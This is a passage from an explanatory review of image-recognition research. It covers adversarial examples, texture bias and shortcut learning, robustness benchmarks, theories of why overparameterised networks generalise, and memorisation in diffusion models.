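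Szegedy and colleagues also questioned researchers' practice of labelling hidden units by looking at the images that activate them most. They compared the top images for single units with those for random directions, which combine all the units in a layer using random weights. The images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit, such as a similar stroke in every digit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that single units have no special status.

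This result is based on looking at a handful of top images. When Bau and colleagues later scored whole feature maps, single units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of units did. Both results can be true, because if a layer gives similar images similar activations, the top images in almost any direction will resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't match anything a person could name.

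### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues initially suspected that adversarial examples were extremely rare points scattered densely among ordinary images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation that needs only one weighted sum.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, since each pixel has three colour values. Suppose every input moves by a single step of brightness, 1/255, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if its weight is negative. Every one of these changes then raises the sum. If the weights average 0.01 in size, the sum moves by

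ε × m × n = 1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9,

where ε is the size of the step, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. That is enough to take the output of a sigmoid unit from 5% to 95%. If the steps go up or down at random instead, most of them cancel out, and with weights all of size 0.01 the sum typically moves by only about 0.015. The perturbation is no more visible in one case than in the other, but its effect is nearly 400 times as large.

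A deep network is not a single sum. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, partly because designers choose functions such as ReLU that are easy to train. Backpropagation can then show which way to move each pixel:

new image = x + ε × sign(derivative of the loss with respect to x).

This takes one backward pass, while the earlier method needed a long search. In the best-known example, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, changing each input value by about one step of brightness makes a network label a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". The network was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the same network whose curve detectors passed seven tests.

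On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used much larger steps of 0.25, which are visible but leave the digits easy for people to read. A classifier with no hidden layer got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A network with hidden layers got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those answers. When both models misread a digit altered to fool the deeper network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The linear account predicts this, because different networks trained on the same task should learn roughly similar weights.

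It also predicts which defences work. Training on adversarial digits reduced the error on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as we'd expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

A weighted sum also becomes more extreme as the input moves further from the training data, which helps explain confident answers to static. Goodfellow and colleagues showed a digit network 10,000 images of noise, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98% of them. About 45% of these answers were 5, and none were 8. The 3Blue1Brown network also classified static as a 5, though nobody seems to have explained why 5 is so common.

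The linear account is incomplete, however. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted these switches between an image and its adversarial version. It found significantly more than along a random direction, and concluded that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because small changes can add up across several linear pieces if their slopes mostly agree. But the extra switches do mean that the calculation above is only a rough guide to a deep network.

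One-pixel attacks are harder to explain this way. Researchers at Kyushu University found that changing one pixel could make a network mistake a taxi for a dog, as Communications of the ACM reported. With the weights in the example above, one pixel could move the sum by at most 0.03, so a network that fails this way must be unusually sensitive at that spot.

### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the weights point in directions people find meaningless because those directions follow real regularities in the data that people cannot see.

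In their definitions, y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and f(x) is the strength of some feature in image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary has altered each image, within a fixed limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. The shape of an ear might be both useful and robust, while a faint pattern across the fur might be useful but not robust. Training doesn't discourage the network from using the fur pattern, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

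The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did the same with every image in the training set, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

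| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random category, with that category as the label | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a fixed other category (every dog towards "cat", for example) | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The third row is the most striking because the visible content of those images is misleading. A network that learned from it would call every dog in the test set a cat and get almost nothing right. One objection to the second row is that the alterations might add a little visible evidence for the new category. Gabriel Goh found that they do, to a small extent, but in the third row that evidence couldn't outweigh the misleading evidence from a whole visible dog.

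So at least some adversarial changes contain information that helps to classify normal photographs, though others apparently don't. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the invisible features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), they may often be small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard for usefulness. If these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The paper concludes that they don't meet this standard. This doesn't overturn the result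 on CIFAR-10, but it suggests that a pattern may help with one task and be of little use elsewhere.

The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how tiny changes can have a large effect, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why those changes so often push the network towards a particular wrong category. In a later theory, features that share hidden units are part of the cause. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes adversarial changes as attacks on the hidden units that matter most for a category.

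### Shortcuts and texture

Networks can also give wrong answers on images that nobody has altered to fool them, if they have learned a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data but isn't the one people intended. For the three-by-three bars, one shortcut is "answer yes if the top row has exactly one black pixel." It is right for all six clean bars, because a vertical bar puts one black pixel in the top row and a horizontal bar puts three or none. Testing a network on clean bars therefore can't show whether it uses this shortcut or the intended rule. On unfamiliar images, the shortcut accepts a single dot in the top row and rejects a vertical bar whose top pixel is missing.

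*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) investigated what image classifiers had learned, using 1,280 pictures across 16 categories. In each picture, shape and texture disagreed, as in a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise mask to limit recurrent processing, and then chose a category. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

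| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People and networks were both nearly perfect on the original photographs, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal this difference. InceptionV1 has circuits for dog heads and cars that detect whether parts are in the right places, but its results on the conflict pictures suggest that texture often outweighs these circuits in the final answer.

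The training data seems largely responsible for this reliance on texture. A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without using overall shape. One whose units each cover at most 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. When trained and tested on the repainted images, the same small-patch design scored only 10% on the same measure, while ResNet-50 scored 79%. After this training, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of the conflict pictures, up from 22%, and was more accurate under nearly every kind of distortion except blur.

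*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the conclusion, arguing that forcing a choice between two cues is a poor way to measure reliance on either. It instead suppresses one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. By this measure, networks trained on everyday photographs rely mainly on local shape, those trained on medical images rely more evenly on several cues including colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images rely heavily on texture.

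According to the paper, the suppression is imperfect because blurring or scrambling one cue always affects the others. The two findings are also more similar than the papers' titles suggest, since a small patch of fur contains short edges and curves, which one researcher might call texture and another local shape. Neither finding suggests that these networks depend on the outline of the whole object as people do.

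### New photographs of familiar things

Cats with elephant skin are rare, so new photographs of the same categories are a better test of whether shortcuts matter in everyday use. To collect them, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded at about the same time, and had paid workers check them using the same instructions. The resulting test set of 10,000 images is known as ImageNet-V2.

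Every network did worse on it, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With this many images, chance could account for only a point or two of the drop.

An obvious suspicion is that a decade of researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most tuning. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and the new accuracy followed a straight line:

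new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, so the progress was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. This is reassuring about tuning but less so about the networks, because a difference in image selection that the researchers had worked hard to avoid lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

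For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about how to turn the object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 images include chairs lying on their backs and teapots seen from above. On the 113 categories that also appear in ImageNet, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, even though the objects were mostly centred and in full view.

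Another cause of this drop was that the networks were given the whole scene, and a room usually contains several objects. A network might answer "table" for a teapot on a table, which is a different mistake from failing to recognise a tilted teapot. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticised the original test for using whole scenes. Running the same networks on just the labelled object improved their performance by 20 to 30%, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).

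### Models trained on the web

These numbers are now out of date. Most leading vision models now train on hundreds of millions of web images or more, usually with captions, rather than on ImageNet alone. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) averaged 86.6% on a group of robustness tests based on ImageNet, without training specifically for ImageNet's categories. Wrong labels account for some of the remaining errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.4% to 82.4% when the researchers corrected the labels.

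These models may be better at handling unfamiliar images, or the images may no longer be unfamiliar. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CLIP, a model that learns to match images to captions. CLIP was known for recognising sketches and paintings, which networks trained on ImageNet recognised poorly. In earlier work, researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well, but millions of other drawings remained in that data.

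Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, drawings or ambiguous, trained a filter on them, and used it to extract 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on these and compared it with one trained on 57 million random web images.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
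|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Drawings made up only about 8% to 14% of the random images, yet without them accuracy on drawings fell by nearly half. The effect was about the same for training sets of every size from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not close the gap. Some of what CLIP learns from photographs does carry over to drawings, since 22% accuracy across hundreds of categories is well above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy.

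In this experiment, removing drawings made almost no difference on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, two of the photograph tests, so drawings can't be the source of recent gains on them. But 57 million photographs probably include many odd angles, so the result doesn't show that the models have learned to recognise objects from any angle.

One way around the problem is to invent images that are unlikely to be on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that older tests used blur, noise and compression, which are now common in training data. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated photographs, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on 16 broad categories. The table shows the results for one large model before and after further training on the same distortions.

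| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Patches of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of other photographs | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers over the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Familiarity still matters a lot. But without training on any of these distortions, the best models matched the best people on the mosaics, glitches and lines, and easily beat them on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests. These results are the best evidence that features have improved along with the data, though nobody can search a web-sized training set for every image that might have helped.

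The newest general-purpose models still do worse on problems labelled unfamiliar in a benchmark. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, overlapping shapes and paper folding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the familiar puzzles and 80.6% of the unfamiliar ones, Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. The benchmark's designers labelled puzzles as unfamiliar without access to these models' training data, so some of the gap may be there only because those puzzles are harder.

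### Inspecting a network that gets the answer right

People who inspect a network usually start with images it handles well. Different rules give the same answers on those images, but different answers when the images change. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), replacing the background with plain grey made most models less accurate on oddly turned objects but made the strongest models more accurate. Apparently, the weaker models had been using the background as a clue, while the stronger ones had been distracted by it.

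Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a network's methods more human, either. Li and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlapped with people's, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as they had for older models. The best models probably use many cues at once, including the background, so they can still get the right answer when one is missing. Finding a sensible cue in the hidden layers therefore doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

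Ilyas and colleagues went further, arguing that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, an explanation based on recognisable features such as ears and tails leaves out part of what determined the answer, and a complete explanation won't make sense to people. They thought the problem had to be fixed during training. Digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues give this some support, since training on adversarial examples also made the first-layer weights more localised and easier to interpret.

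Training on more data has not had the same benefit so far. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They used a second network to break each model's activations into separate features, then showed people examples of what activated a feature and asked them to click where it would be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a model trained on labelled images scored 86. Four newer models of about the same size, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80, and a model's performance on other tasks did not predict its score. When people described the features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking test.

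## Explanations of why most unfamiliar images get the right answer (2017 to 2026)

Most image networks don't fail on new images, even with far more weights than training images. Theorists long assumed that such networks would memorise the training images and fail on new ones, as Communications of the ACM recounts. The networks may succeed because something in their design or training restricts them to a small set of sensible rules and so prevents them from memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on labels that could only be memorised.

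The researchers gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset, a random label, so one dog might be labelled "airplane" and another "ship". They then trained several networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows the results for networks trained without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
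|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. They also fit images of pure static. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

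Memorising takes surprisingly few weights. For n images with d inputs each, Zhang and colleagues constructed a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights that fits any labels. It first computes a weighted sum of each image's inputs, z, which is different for every image. Hidden unit j then computes ReLU(z − b_j), with the biases chosen so that the image with the lowest z activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The first output weight can therefore be set to fit the first image, the second to fit the second image without changing the answer for the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10, this takes 103,072 weights, a small fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

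So the Inception network could have memorised the true labels too, yet it got 86% of new photographs right. Its size, design and training procedure were the same for true and random labels, so an explanation based only on these would predict the same result for both and can't be complete. The 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, therefore requires any proposed measure of how well a network will do on new data to give different values for true and random labels.

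Techniques for discouraging memorisation don't explain why networks get most unfamiliar images right. Randomly cropping the images and shrinking the weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. Evidently a network can memorise exceptions while learning a rule that works for everything else.

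A second result further weakened the textbook view that test error falls as a model grows, then rises once the model has enough freedom to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that the error often falls again if the model keeps growing after it fits the training data perfectly, a pattern they called double descent. At the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every example, so there is almost no alternative way to fit them. Larger models can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to select one of the better ones. The effect also occurs outside neural networks, and physicists had described it by 1989.

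Researchers have proposed four main explanations of why training tends to produce networks that classify most unfamiliar images correctly. They cover only new images of the same general kind as the training images, so they don't give a reason to expect the right answer for an adversarial example or a teapot seen from above.

### A weighted vote of the training images

Perhaps the network is doing something much simpler than its structure suggests. Suppose that its score for a new image x is

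f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_nK(x, x_n),

where x₁ to x_n are the training images, K measures how similar two images are, and training sets the votes a₁ to a_n. K is known as a kernel. A formula like this can fit random labels, but if similar images have similar labels, it also gives reasonable answers for images in between.

The example about apes and onions works this way. Each species activates two shared units and one of its own, so K, the number of active units two species share, is 3 for a species with itself and 2 for two different species. After training on the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the chimpanzee's vote is 1/3, and the gorilla's score is 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. After training on all three facts, the votes are 5/7 for the chimpanzee and −2/7 each for the gibbon and the orangutan, so the gorilla's score is 2 × (5/7 − 2/7 − 2/7) = 2/7. Both scores match those from adjusting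 the weights.

That network was a single weighted sum. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the idea to networks with hidden layers by defining

K(x, x′) = the sum over all weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w).

A training step on image x_i moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the score f(x_i). If the step is small, the score of another image x therefore changes by the step size times the error on x_i times K(x, x_i). K is high when the same weights matter for both images, so training on one changes the score of the other.

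In an ordinary network, the kernel K changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, because with so many weights, each one barely has to move. The trained network is then exactly its random starting function plus a weighted vote with a fixed K. K divides the training data into patterns, each with a strength λ. With a squared-error loss, the error remaining in a pattern after training for time t is proportional to e^(−λt). At t = 5, less than 1% of the error remains for a pattern with λ = 1, while 95% remains for one with λ = 0.01. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first, which is a reason to stop training early, before it fits the noise.

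The account has some experimental support. Wide networks trained on MNIST behaved much as the theory predicts. Ordinary kernel methods can also fit random labels and still do well on real data, so this combination, which seemed strange in neural networks, doesn't require a deep network.

But the proof needs conditions that real networks don't meet. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists infinite width, an infinitesimal learning rate and weights that stay close to their starting values (lazy training). The wider the layers, the less each hidden unit's activation changes during training, so it is hard to see how a network that meets these conditions could develop a curve detector. Zhao (2026) likewise notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems about lazy training may explain why wide networks reach a good fit but not how they learn features.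 *Deep learning* (2021), a review of research on networks that fit their training data perfectly, reports that none of the results it covers shows any benefit from more layers.

### Structure that suits images

The random-label table contains some evidence for a different explanation, that convolutional layers help networks classify new images. The plain network has slightly more weights than the small Inception and also fits the training images perfectly, but its accuracy on new photographs is 33 percentage points lower. The main difference is that Inception has convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole image. Without shared filters, a plain network can fit the training set and still miss a familiar feature in a new position.

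Convolution can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't stop Inception from memorising random labels or static. It makes some rules easier to learn but excludes few of the rules that fit the data. Even without convolution, the plain network got 52% right, about five times what guessing would give.

Networks can also learn this structure from data. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that vision transformers have much less of it built in, yet after training they can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do. Convolutional networks aren't perfectly consistent because they skip pixels when they make their feature maps coarser. Wilson also describes networks that are initially biased toward a symmetry but can depart from it if the data don't fit it. They often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and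 much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

### Learning which parts are interchangeable

Images also have a hierarchical structure, in which objects consist of parts and those parts consist of smaller parts. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built an artificial task with only this structure, called the random hierarchy model, to measure how many examples a network needs.

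The task generates each input from its label. A label can turn into any of m groups of s high-level features, much as a face can have various kinds of eyes and mouth. Each of those features can turn into any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, so the final input has sᴸ features. The rules are random, except that no group can come from two different labels or features. Two inputs with the same label may have no low-level features in common, so comparing a new input with the training examples feature by feature helps little.

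With n_c labels, deep networks needed about

P = n_c × mᴸ

training examples to bring their error down to a tenth of what guessing would give. The table shows what this means for eight labels, eight features to choose from at each level, and eight interchangeable pairs for each feature.

| Levels | Features in the input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
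| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |

In tests with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. If that holds for four levels, a network that needed only 1% of the possible inputs would still need nearly three trillion examples.

The formula for deep networks comes from a counting argument. Two pairs of low-level features are synonyms if they stand for the same higher-level feature. For any given label, synonyms occur equally often, so a network can identify them by comparing these frequencies. Because the rules are random, a pair is somewhat more common with some labels than with others. With v possible features, the relative size of these differences is about √(mv/mᴸ), which for the three-level task is √(64/512) = 0.35.

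A small training set hides these differences in random variation. Among P examples, a given pair occurs at a given position with a given label about P/(n_c × m × v) times, and a count of c typically varies by a fraction 1/√c. With 4,096 examples, the expected count is 4,096/512 = 8 and the variation is 1/√8 = 0.35, equal to the differences. With many fewer examples, the network can't tell synonyms from other pairs. Setting the variation equal to the differences gives P = n_c × mᴸ for any number of levels.

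Cagnetta and colleagues checked that trained networks learn synonyms by replacing pairs in the input with synonyms and measuring how much the hidden activations changed. From the second layer on, the activations stopped responding to these replacements at about the training set size where the answers became accurate. Later layers did the same for higher-level synonyms. This is better evidence about hidden layers than labels for units, because it tests what a layer ignores as well as what it responds to.

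Deep plain networks, which have no shared filters, learned the task from a similar number of examples, so depth mattered here rather than convolution. Deep networks trained in the lazy way, whose hidden units hardly changed, again needed impractically many examples, even when their wiring matched the hierarchy. A weighted vote with a fixed kernel therefore can't explain success on this task.

It is less clear whether this explains success on photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 would require between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 interchangeable versions of each part. That is comparable to what modern networks need, but the range is wide, and nobody has counted how many interchangeable versions a real part, such as a dog's ear, has. Parts in real images also overlap, vary continuously and can be ambiguous, unlike those in the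 artificial task.

### A preference for simple rules

Starting with all weights at zero, training on the fact that chimpanzees like onions gave the three active units weights of 1/3 each. Any three weights that add up to 1 would have fitted that fact, including 0, 0 and 1, which would have left the gorilla's score at zero. Training found the weights with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent always finds the smallest weights that fit perfectly when it trains a single weighted sum this way, even though the training goal doesn't include keeping weights small. Many researchers suspect that something similar happens in deep networks.

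Wilson argues that a preference of this kind makes the behaviour of deep networks much less mysterious. His main example is a polynomial,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_Jxᴶ,

trained to fit the data while keeping a penalty small. The penalty is the sum of γʲ × w_j², with γ greater than 1, so high powers cost more than low ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial becomes a straight line, even if it could use powers up to 150. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise. It therefore reproduces the main finding of the random-label experiment without any hidden layers. In another test, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did at least as well as an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15, for every amount of data and every level of complexity that Wilson tried.

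For networks, the argument relies on a theorem that is decades old. Choose a way of encoding networks as files before looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network then satisfies

error on new images ≤ error on training images + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where C is roughly the size of the compressed network in bits and n is the number of training images. The number of weights doesn't appear. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits can do at most 26 percentage points worse on new images than on the training images. For 1,000 bits, the figure is 8 points.

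For random labels, by contrast, the theorem correctly gives no useful guarantee. There are ten possible labels, so each takes about 3.3 bits to record, and a network that has learned all 50,000 must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. This makes the last term more than 100%. Wilson cites a refined bound from 2022 that guarantees an error of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. The actual error is lower, but earlier bounds for networks of this size often exceeded 100%.

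This preference may come from the network's architecture. One group drew weights at random, instead of training them, until a network happened to fit the training data, and it did about as well on new data as a trained network. This suggests that most sets of weights that fit the data give reasonable rules, though the method only works for small problems, since random guessing would never produce a full-size image classifier. Another popular explanation is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each update from a small random sample of images. The randomness might help the network escape poor solutions, but according to research that Wilson cites, training with all the images at every step works nearly as well.

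The most direct criticism comes from three philosophers, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical theory has a theorem about simple sets of rules. If a training method chooses from a small enough set, its accuracy on the training data is a reliable guide to its accuracy on new data. The newer accounts call an individual rule simple, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but they can fit any labels on suitably chosen points because α can be enormous.

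Wilson's theorem applies to individual networks, but it only gives a useful guarantee if some network both fits the data and compresses well. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is an assumption about the data, which itself needs explaining. They are right that the theorem doesn't explain why such a network exists for photographs, but it still explains why a compressible network that fits its training photographs will do well on similar ones. Lin and colleagues attributed the existence of such networks to the simplicity of the physical processes behind images. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the claim that the world is simple is too broad to explain much, and suggest that the way people collect and sort data may contribute.

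A simple rule can also be wrong. The shortcut for the three-by-three bars is very simple, since it checks only the top row. A preference for simple rules may well explain some of a network's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Between the training images or beyond them

People often say that neural networks can interpolate between training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. The distinction is clear for single numbers, where 5 lies between 3 and 8 but 12 does not. For images, the usual equivalent of that range is the convex hull, which contains every blend of the training images in proportions that add up to 100%. A new image counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

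By this definition, networks almost never interpolate. For example, every pixel in the bar images is either 0 or 1, so a blend of different images has a fractional value wherever they disagree and can never equal another image. All 506 images that the bar network was not designed for are therefore outside the hull, including a vertical bar with one stray pixel.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) made the general case in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, citing a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to be inside the convex hull of the training points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is roughly 10¹³ points, and even MNIST's small images have 784 dimensions.

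Networks might interpolate between hidden activations rather than between pixels. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues took the activations from a 512-unit layer of a trained ResNet-18 and selected 10, 20 or 30 of the units at random. The table shows how many test images were inside the hull of the training images.

| Test images | 10 units | 20 units | 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
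| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Other papers had reached similar conclusions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that any success on new examples requires extrapolation in this sense when the data has many dimensions. According to *Over-parameterization* (2022), image classification requires significant, though limited, extrapolation even with only 64 features.

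Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the hull can be misleading when activations follow a curve. Suppose two units respond to a line at angle θ with activations (cos θ, sin θ), and the training set contains only lines at 0° and 90°, whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every weighted average of those two pairs adds up to 1. A line at 45° has activations of about (0.71, 0.71), which add up to about 1.41, so it is outside the hull even though its angle is between the training angles.

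To allow for this, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 activations of a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and most test images were inside the hull when he used those numbers as coordinates. However, the last hidden layer comes just before the answer. It may have so few dimensions because the earlier layers have already discarded most of what makes one dog different from another, which may be the hard part of recognising a new image.

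The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether an input falls inside or outside the convex hull of the training data does little to predict whether a network will be right. Bonnasse-Gahot found much the same, and reported that distance from the nearest training examples predicted accuracy better. The most accurate networks depended on this closeness more than the others did. For classifiers, "close to the training images in the last hidden layer" is therefore a more useful description than "interpolation" or "extrapolation". That description fits less well for the recurrent networks that solved mazes far larger than any in their training.

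### Networks that make new images

A classifier's one-word answer gives little information about how the network reached it. Image generators produce a whole picture, which researchers can compare with the training images pixel by pixel. Most of this research uses diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise added to images. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

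This is a particularly clean test because the best possible score in training comes from memorising. For a noisy image y, the guess with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training images, where image x_i has a weight proportional to

exp(−|y − x_i|² / 2σ²),

and σ is the amount of noise. Imagine two training images with a single pixel each, one with the value 0 and the other 10. If the current value is 4 and σ = 5, the best guess is about 4.0, since either image could be the original. When σ has dropped to 1, the best guess for the same value is 0.0005. As the noise decreases, the average settles on one training image, so a perfectly trained network could only copy. Real generators mostly don't, and something must therefore prevent them from reaching the best score.

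In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then started both networks from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced faces from their own sets. With 1,000, they made distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks made nearly identical faces that did not resemble the closest images in either training set.

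This agreement is hard to explain by memorisation, because the networks had no training images in common. Unlike a test score, it also shows that the result hardly depended on which photographs each network had seen. However, the researchers recognised that two networks of the same design could agree on the same mistake. The agreement shows that the design and the general character of the data determine the result, but not that the result is correct.

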